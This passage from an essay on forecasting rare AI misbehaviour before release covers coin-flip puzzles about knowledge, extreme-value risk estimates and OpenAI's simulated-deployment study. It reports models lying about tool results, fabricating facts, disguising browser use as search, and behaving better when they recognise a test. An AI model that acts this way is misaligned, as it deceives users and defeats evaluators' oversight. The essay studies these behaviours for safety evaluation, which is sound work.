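4. She doesn't know that the flipper won't reach coin 1.

They are inconsistent. If she knows that the flipper won't reach coin 1,000, then she knows that coin 999 won't land tails, so she knows that the flipper won't reach coin 999. The same reasoning applies to coin 998, and so on down to coin 1. She never combines several uncertain pieces of knowledge, so the puzzle doesn't depend on multi-premise closure.

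The fourth claim is safe, because the flipper will certainly flip coin 1 and nobody can know something false. The second is also hard to deny, because anyone who knows the rules can see that if coin 999 landed tails, the flipper would go on to coin 1,000.

That leaves the first and third claims. Denying the first means saying that the spectator can't know that 999 coins won't all land tails, even though the chance that they will is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Dorr and colleagues argue that this would eliminate most knowledge of the future. They consider a leaf on a maple tree that sheds all its leaves every winter. Suppose that in any given hour the leaf will very probably stay on the tree. If nobody can ever rule out a long run of tails, nobody can rule out a long run of hours in which the leaf stays on the tree, so nobody can know that it will be gone by February. Even in February, somebody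 who hadn't looked at the tree couldn't know that the leaf was gone.

Rothschild and Spectre (2017), in *At the threshold of knowledge*, doubt that the problem extends so far. They find the leaf unrealistic and suggest radioactive decay as a closer physical parallel, but they are unsure how much ordinary knowledge depends on such processes. Bacon (2014), in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, gives a more everyday example. If a hacker has made one guess at someone's ten-digit password, the owner seems to know that the guess failed, though it had one chance in ten billion of succeeding. It is hard to explain how she knows this if nobody can rule out an equally improbable run of coin flips.

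Dorr and colleagues therefore reject the third claim. There must be some coin that the spectator knows won't land tails, even though she knows it is fair and, for all she knows, the flipper will reach it. This is odd, and it is odder with biased coins. Suppose a model, like a biased coin, shows B in one reply out of 1,000, and its developer will withdraw it at the first instance. The evaluator surely knows that it won't last a million replies, so there is an earliest reply that she knows it won't reach. She knows that the model won't give a clean reply just before that one, because a clean reply would keep it in use. Yet for all she knows the model will reach that previous reply, and she knows that 99.9% of its replies are clean.

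To make this easier to accept, Dorr and colleagues keep a weaker principle. If the flipper will in fact flip a fair coin, nobody knows beforehand that it won't land tails. This principle doesn't apply to the coins that cause the puzzle, because the flipper never reaches them. To keep it, however, they must deny that people who know something are always in a position to know that they know it. An evaluator could then know that a forecast is true without being able to tell that she knows, and her knowledge would be of limited use to a developer who asks her.

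They also lean towards a more general principle that nobody can know something if there is, or will be, a substantial chance that it is false. This rules out knowing the universal forecast, which has a 63% chance of being false. It may sometimes rule out knowing the single-case forecast too. Suppose the decoder draws an unlikely first word that raises the chance of B to 50%, but the reply still comes out clean. On this principle, the evaluator never knew that the reply would be clean, because there was a substantial chance of B after the first word.

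### A threshold for knowledge

Rothschild and Spectre argue that anyone who thinks knowledge requires a minimum probability already has a reason to reject the third claim. Suppose the minimum is 99%. The flipper reaches coin 8 only after seven tails, so the chance that he won't reach it is 99.2%, and the spectator can know that he won't. The chance that he won't reach coin 7 is 98.4%, which is too low for her to know it. But coin 7 lands tails only if all of the first seven coins do, so the chance that it won't land tails is again 99.2%. So she can know that coin 7 won't land tails without knowing that the flipper won't reach it.

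This removes much of the mystery. In this game, "Coin 7 won't land tails" means only that at least one of the first seven coins will land heads, although it sounds like a prediction that coin 7 itself will.

A threshold also prevents knowledge about a limited number of replies from extending to knowledge that the model will never show B. If each reply has a one-in-ten-million chance of showing B, the evaluator can know that the next 100,000 replies will all be clean, because the probability of that is just over 99%. She cannot know this of the next ten million. A threshold therefore violates multi-premise closure, the principle that someone who knows several things can also know what follows from them together. She could know of each of a hundred batches of 100,000 replies that it will be clean, yet be unable to know that all the batches will be.

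The 99% threshold is arbitrary, and the real boundary may be vague. Rothschild and Spectre reply that the third claim fails wherever one draws the line, so standard accounts of vagueness can't be used to defend it. A more serious limitation is that they treat the threshold as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. They accept that people often don't know that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Their view can therefore be used only to show that the evaluator lacks knowledge, as with "never".

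### Which outcomes count as normal

Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, try to say when the spectator has such knowledge. On their account, people may assume by default that things are not much less normal than they could be, given the evidence. A belief that rests on this assumption is knowledge if it is true in every situation that fits the evidence and is at least as normal as the actual one. In the coin game, a longer run of tails is less normal. Suppose a chance of one in 1,000 counts as substantial. Before the game, the spectator can know that a coin will land heads within the first ten flips, if one does. If she then sees the first five land tails, she loses this knowledge, because the flipper now has a one-in-32 chance of reaching coin 11.

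This account treats the reply with the unlikely first word differently. If B counts as less normal than a clean ending, the evaluator may have known that the reply would be clean until she saw how it began. The account also implies that whenever she knows something, she can know that she knows it.

But Goodman and Salow's model keeps closure over many premises, so it again allows knowledge of "never" claims. They imagine a million separate coin games, most of which will have normal outcomes. In the model, the spectator can know in advance that those games will all turn out normally, although the chance of this was very low. By the same reasoning, an evaluator whose universal forecast came true could have known it all along, even though it had a 37% chance of being true. Goodman and Salow recognise that this conflicts with the principle that nobody can know something while knowing that it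 has a substantial chance of being false.

B can't be abnormal just because it is improbable. The exact reply the model is about to give may well have a chance far below one in ten million, and the evaluator has no reason to rule that reply out.

Smith raises this problem with 100 flips of a fair coin. A run of 100 heads is exactly as probable as any particular mixed sequence of heads and tails. On a "lavish" view, people are justified in believing of every sequence that it won't come up, while on an "austere" view they aren't justified in believing this of any sequence. Most people intuitively dismiss 100 heads but not the mixed sequence, which Smith calls the differential stance. He finds this stance in Goodman and Salow's work and argues against it.

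One of his objections concerns a lottery decided by 100 coin flips, with one ticket for each possible sequence. On the differential stance, someone might be justified in believing that there will be between 42 and 58 heads. If her ticket has 59 heads and her friend's has 58, she should then want to swap, and perhaps even pay to do so. That would be silly, since the two tickets are equally likely to win. In another example, she finds a yellow dot on one side of each coin, heads on some and tails on others. A sequence of heads and tails that looked jumbled may now be the one in which every dot lands face up. It seems wrong that painting dots on coins could change what anyone is justified in believing about how they will land.

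In later work, Goodman and Salow make justification depend on how outcomes are grouped, and the question under discussion can determine the grouping. If the question is whether the next reply will show B, the evaluator sorts replies into two groups, and the group with B is tiny. If the question is exactly what the model will say, each reply is its own group, and she can rule out very little. Smith objects that what it is rational to do can't depend on the grouping in this way. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have the same objection.

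Smith tentatively prefers the austere stance, but it has a drawback too. He imagines a cat in a sealed box that will fill with lethal gas if 100 coins land in one particular sequence. On the austere stance, someone who knows about the mechanism isn't justified in believing the cat will survive, only that it very probably will. He denies that this leads to scepticism about everything. A weighing scale has a function, and a badly wrong reading means something has interfered with it, so people may normally trust the reading even though random noise affects it. He concedes that specific information about a random process can remove this justification.

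An evaluator has that sort of information. The usual formula gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens, some possible series of draws would produce B. On the austere stance, she is justified in believing only that B is very unlikely. A user who has never heard of decoders might be justified in believing outright that B will not occur in the next reply, which is an awkward result for a theory of justification.

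### Knowing the probability instead

Perhaps the evaluator should aim to know how likely a behaviour is, rather than whether it will occur. Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a person can know that it will probably rain without knowing that it will. In her view, a degree of confidence can itself be knowledge, even if it isn't a belief about objective chances. The evaluator could therefore know that the next reply is very unlikely to show B, even if the reply turns out to show it.

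This suits random processes well. Probabilities combine by arithmetic, so small risks add up over many replies, and a low risk in each reply doesn't justify concluding that B will never happen. A developer weighing the harm B could do against the benefits of release needs a probability anyway.

However, the evaluator still has to learn the probability, and the possibility of a fluke can make that difficult too. Dorr and colleagues describe someone who flips a double-headed coin repeatedly until she knows that it isn't fair. There must be a first flip after which she knows this. Just before that flip, she couldn't rule out that the coin was fair and about to land heads. The coin then lands heads, as it would if that were true, so it is hard to see how she can now rule it out. They put limited weight on this argument because some philosophers already reject the principle behind it. Bacon makes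 a similar point about 1,000 coins that are either all fair or all double-headed. Someone who sees them all land heads can conclude that the coins are double-headed only if she could already rule out that 1,000 fair coins would all land heads.

Smith's theory implies that a long run of heads does not justify believing that a coin is double-headed. He denies that people learn laws of nature in a similar way. But evaluators learn rates from runs of trials, so this implication is serious for them.

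If flukes can ever be ruled out, it depends on how improbable a fluke the evaluator has to dismiss. To know that B occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, she has to dismiss the possibility that the rate is 1 in 1,000 and she got a clean run by luck. At that rate, a clean run has a 5% chance, which is too high for her to claim knowledge. To know that B occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 replies, she has to dismiss a clean run at a rate of 1 in 100, which is about as improbable as 43 tails in a row with a fair coin. If real requests resemble her tests, this second forecast is the one she can most plausibly claim to know, though it is ten times weaker than the one she made.

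### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Under the rule of three, every clean reply counts the same, whether the request had a 5% chance of producing B or almost none. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test, even when the reply is clean, by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces B. For a particular piece of harmful text, they can compute this from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

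Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest requests. They use a result from extreme value theory: the largest values in samples from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. They assume that the highest values of −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, follow one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

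For example, suppose that the riskiest request in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. An evaluator could therefore forecast a serious risk from a test in which B never appeared.

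To test this, they had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, and forecast what would happen among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it. The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. For forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 requests.

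| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, even apart from underestimating the risk less often, but it is still not very precise. An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very inaccurate. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. Larger evaluation sets also helped the extreme-value method much more than the log-normal one.

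They repeated the exercise with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. This time they varied the developer's standing instructions to the model and forecast the highest probability of the bad answer. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. This is a good result, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does on a real task.

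A forecast that is within a factor of ten 72% of the time isn't knowledge on any of the accounts above. It can still be useful, particularly if the evaluator reports the size of her likely error. But a line fitted to ten data points is fragile, and the simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, which is a smaller jump than going from 3,000 tests to ten million uses. The method also assumes that test and deployment requests share a distribution. This may fail because, as Jones and colleagues note, people trying to misuse a model may change their requests in response to how it behaves.

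Several later papers reduce the computation needed for the first step, estimating the elicitation probability. Simple repeated sampling is inefficient when nearly every reply is clean. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) interrupt replies partway through and take more samples from the beginnings that look most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal states. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses which requests to sample again after a first round of clean replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare outputs over random inputs, with no randomness in the decoder, and proposes using such estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

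Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, carry out both steps. They estimate the risk of each request with a more efficient sampling method, then use extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among untested requests. They report that this works, but theirs was an easier test of extrapolation. They split 7,725 requests (309 harmful questions with 25 rewordings of each) at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for "deployment". The deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and a random split would put rewordings of the same question in both.

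*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends extreme-value forecasting beyond language models and trains agents to make their worst failures easier to forecast. Like the other two studies, it simulates deployment by randomly splitting one set of tasks. All three studies therefore tested forecasts on more cases than the evaluators had tested, but not on a different kind of case.

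## Reliability depends on which cases are counted

A forecasting method's success rate can change enormously depending on which cases are counted. In the studies of rare behaviour, researchers took their test requests from the same set as the requests they were forecasting about, but an evaluator working before a real release can't do this, because the requests she is forecasting about don't exist yet.

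### One forecast, many classes

Philosophers call this the generality problem when it arises for reliabilist theories such as Goldman's. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, a man looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree nearby. The process behind his belief happened only once, but it belongs to many types, such as seeing something, seeing something in good light, and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types differ in reliability, so a reliabilist has to say which type matters.

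If the type of process is very broad, such as seeing, a belief formed in good light is no better justified than one formed in fog. If the type is so narrow that it contains only a single belief, the process is 100% reliable whenever that belief is true, so every lucky guess is justified. Conee and Feldman argued that nobody had found a principled way to choose a type between these extremes.

Probability has a similar difficulty, called the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases used to calculate how often something happens. John Venn observed in the nineteenth century that any individual belongs to indefinitely many such classes. A man of fifty may also be a smoker and a farmer, and each of these groups has a different death rate. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But narrow classes contain few cases, so the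 class that best fits the individual often has the weakest evidence.

The evaluator with 3,000 clean replies has this problem. Suppose 300 of her tests were long conversations, 60 gave the model tools such as a web browser, and 12 were long conversations with tools. The table shows the highest rate of B compatible with her results at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Class of requests | Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate of B |
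|---|---|---|
| All requests | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Long conversations | 300 | 1% |
| Requests with tools | 60 | 5% |
| Long conversations with tools | 12 | 22% |
| Requests from next year's users | 0 | none |

If the next request is a long conversation with tools, it belongs to each of the first four classes, so she could quote any of the four bounds without an arithmetic error.

The mixture of requests can also change. The overall rate of B is the average of its rates in each kind of request, weighted by that kind's share of the traffic. Suppose the model shows B in 2% of requests with tools and never otherwise. She would still have about a 30% chance of seeing no B in 60 replies with tools. Requests with tools make up 2% of her sample, so the overall rate is 0.04% and her forecast of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is true. If next year's users turn tools on for 20% of their requests, the overall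 rate rises to 0.4% and the same forecast is false, although the model has not changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test a method and the cases to which it is later applied.

She can remove some of the ambiguity by naming the class in the forecast, for instance "fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to this product's users in March". Everyone then knows what would make the forecast true. Her method's reliability is still unclear, because it depends on which earlier forecasts count as part of its record. These might be all forecasts from random samples, only those about models from the same developer, or only those about behaviour like B. Conee and Feldman considered and rejected the proposal that context settles such questions. A developer's decision at least narrows the choice, because she needs a record from releases like the one she is planning.

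### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a record in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they had access to real conversations between users and earlier models, which most evaluators lack.

The researchers randomly sampled recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the new replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven of these concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about the results of tools, and stating in the model's private reasoning that it is in a test. The researchers used the share of simulated replies in each category as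 their forecast of its rate after release. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

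The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. They did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the answers, but too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, describes the forecasts simply as pre-registered.

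The study compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. The other method assumes each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

### Forecasting whether a misbehaviour will become more common

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases across all 20 categories, counting only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where the simulation can be compared with challenging prompts, it was right in 92% of such cases, while the prompts gave the right direction in 54%.

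These percentages come from a small number of cases. Nine comparable categories across three releases make 27 cases, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 of them.

| Cases counted | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| The 13 whose observed rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The 12 whose forecast rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 10 (83%) | 6 (50%) |

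The bottom row is calculated from the study's rounded rates, so its counts could be off by one. It is more useful to a developer, who can see before release which forecasts show a large change but not which real rates will change. The 92% figure is accurate, but it covers cases that nobody can identify before release.

The comparison also slightly understates the reliability of the challenging prompts. Three of their six errors among the 13 cases concerned extremism. The prompts had produced no bad replies on that topic from any model, so they could not indicate a change in either direction.

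### Forecasting how common it will be

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the observed ones. Across 60 pairs (20 categories in each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7.

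The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knows roughly which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulated and observed rates. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows how the two methods differ. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

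| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation was extremely accurate on lying about tools, which became three times as common. It predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, but the rate rose. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

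The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat "same rate as before" on average. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts, and found no support for that prediction (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, largely because of fabricated facts. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. The old rate is a good forecast when little changes, but it can never predict a change. A developer might reasonably accept a somewhat worse average score to get some warning of changes.

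The simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, and the difference in average score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues advise against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction reduced the simulation's advantage.

### Where the errors came from

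Errors could come from changes in users' conversations since the older model's time, or from the simulation's failure to reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rates must have come mainly from the simulation. They then compared this replay with the one that used older conversations to isolate the effect of the change in conversations.

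Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had copied ChatGPT's conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves real users, and say they have since fixed the problem. The fix is encouraging but still has to be tested on a later release. The worst forecast concerned a behaviour involving a browser tool, whose results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the state of the outside world.

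The changes in conversations were less harmful, but these models were released within months of each other and served similar users. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. They also found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Even conversations with a single model, such as GPT-5.2, are therefore a mixed class, and a forecast for an average week may be wrong about a particular one.

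For agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only network services, a model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This shows that a simulation can look realistic, which is weaker evidence of reliable prediction than a correct forecast. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as an agent but no observed rates to compare them with.

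The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would have no new misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and a search of its real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the search never misses anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the search found one fairly common behaviour in retrospect.

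### The developer graded its own forecasts

OpenAI made the models, the forecasts, the graders and the measurements of what happened. Outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private. The published failures make it less likely that OpenAI deliberately flattered its results, but they do not replace an independent check.

A separate difficulty is that the graders, which use GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. If they overlook half the fabricated facts in both, the forecast and the observed rate will agree perfectly, but both will be half the true rate. The study therefore tests how well one can forecast the graders' verdicts. The researchers had checked the graders in earlier work, but for several categories the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended, and future models may reveal less there.

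Outside evaluators can try the method on public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers allowed researchers to publish in 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

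Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined WildChat more closely, with some additional models. They found that 95% of forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. They reported errors about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. The direction makes sense because about two thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user, and old chats like these are poor evidence about agents, though reasonable evidence about chatting.

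### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Requests in a test and in real use can be similar and still belong to different classes if the model treats them differently. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. The evaluator whose software added a header to every request encountered a simple form of this, because the model never showed B when the header was present.

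Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from tests or real use. The copies classified 98.9–100% of traditional test runs as tests, apparently because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones, which is almost the same rate.

Being able to recognise a test does not mean that a model behaves differently in one. If requests are otherwise alike, the error that evaluation awareness causes is

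rate in tests − rate in use = (a − b) × (r − s),

where a and b are the shares of test and real cases that the model takes for tests, r is its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and s is its rate when it doesn't. If r and s are equal, recognition does no harm. If a and b are equal, even a model that behaves very differently in tests will not mislead the evaluator about its overall rate.

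A model might never show B when it thinks it is in a test, but show it in 1% of replies otherwise. If it thought it was in a test in 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, B would occur in 0.01% of test replies and 0.95% of real ones. The evaluator would then have about a 74% chance of getting 3,000 replies without B, even though the model shows B nearly ten times as often in real use as she forecasts. With the simulation's shares of 5.1% and 5.4%, the two rates would be almost identical. This is a strong argument for testing on realistic conversations, although it assumes that a model that can recognise a test when asked also does so unprompted.

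Researchers have mostly measured whether models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial developer's range, the newest model scored highest. They also found that a conversation keeps traces of the model that first wrote it, even after another model has rewritten the last several messages. These traces probably had little effect on the results of Williams and colleagues, who used one GPT-5 model to replay another's conversations. They could affect the results when an outsider tests a different company's model on old ChatGPT conversations.

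Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity can be inspected. For all six, the researchers could use that activity to partly distinguish test requests from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was almost useless for predicting which replies would show it.

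Evidence about behaviour is less consistent. According to a summary by Bharadwaj, researchers at Goodfire and Britain's AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this makes them appear safer than they are. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared a test of whether six models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex. The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

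A model's view of the test's purpose may explain some of this. In Hsu and Arnesen's test, models that correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety.

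These are correlations, and a request that looks dangerous may cause both the refusal and the remark about a safety test. When the researchers removed such remarks and let the model continue, the effect was much smaller. In the comparison that *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* treats as the least confounded, a remark about a safety test raised refusals by about four points.

Telling a model that it is in a test comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up,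 an evaluator who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such cues hardly matter would have been badly wrong about Fable 5.2.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signal that it is in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing this signal modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that the model may use the same signal to spot misuse in real life, in which case suppressing it makes the model seem to behave worse than it does in real use.

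Developers do not always estimate how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, a model acting as judge concluded that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the report gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the test results in either direction.

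### What the record supports

The simulation's reliability depends partly on how exact a forecast must be to count as true. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and 19 were within a factor of five. If each forecast had only to say, like the evaluator's, whether a behaviour would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, 19 would also have been right. The exception is sexual content, which the simulation put at 92 per 100,000 replies and which occurred in 110 per 100,000. Calculator hacking would count as a success, despite the 21-fold error, because both the forecast and the observed rate are well under 1 in 1,000.

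These results justify expecting that replaying recent conversations will usually forecast, to within a factor of two, how often OpenAI's graders report a familiar misbehaviour. This applies to ordinary ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models in the weeks after a release. Occasionally the forecast will be far too low. OpenAI also says the method isn't suitable for behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would still occur about 50 times in ten million messages, so finding no cases in a simulation doesn't justify forecasting that there will be none in use.

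Nobody has yet shown that the claim extends to agents doing long tasks, other companies' models or users who start doing something new. An evaluator can still make forecasts for these cases, but she can't assume that the success rate from ChatGPT will hold.

Even for ChatGPT, 20 forecasts are less evidence than they seem, because they all came from the same software and concerned the same model in the same two weeks. A single fault could have spoiled many of them together. A developer about to release another model needs to know how often the method works on new models, so the cases to count are releases. Williams and colleagues have only one release for which they made forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

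## Whether knowledge requires understanding the system

Suppose an evaluator builds up the missing track record. Before each of fifty releases, she replays conversations, counts the instances of B and reports the rate, and nearly all her forecasts come close. She doesn't know why any of the models behaves as it does, and her method doesn't require her to. Does she know how often the fifty-first model will show B, or would she first have to understand the model?

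### Trust without transparency

According to computational reliabilism, a person may not need to understand an AI system to know how it will behave. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the theory for computer simulations, which go through too many steps for a person to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the elements of it that bear on the result. The opacity is essential if human limits mean that the person could never know them all. Requiring people to check every step before believing a result would therefore rule out believing any large simulation.

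Durán and Formanek abandon that rule and adapt Goldman's reliabilism to computers. A researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Her reasons for thinking it reliable come from outside the simulation, and they identify four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
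- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques used.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates. The second is whether the algorithm draws on established knowledge of its subject. The third is social and includes replication and debate among the people who have to accept or reject the results. None of the indicators guarantees reliability, and their importance varies from case to case.

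Durán contrasts this with transparency, the approach of justifying an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings produced it. He objects that this is circular, since the functions that produced an output can't also establish that it is true. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. By Durán's account, it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its classifications, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any established research on crime.

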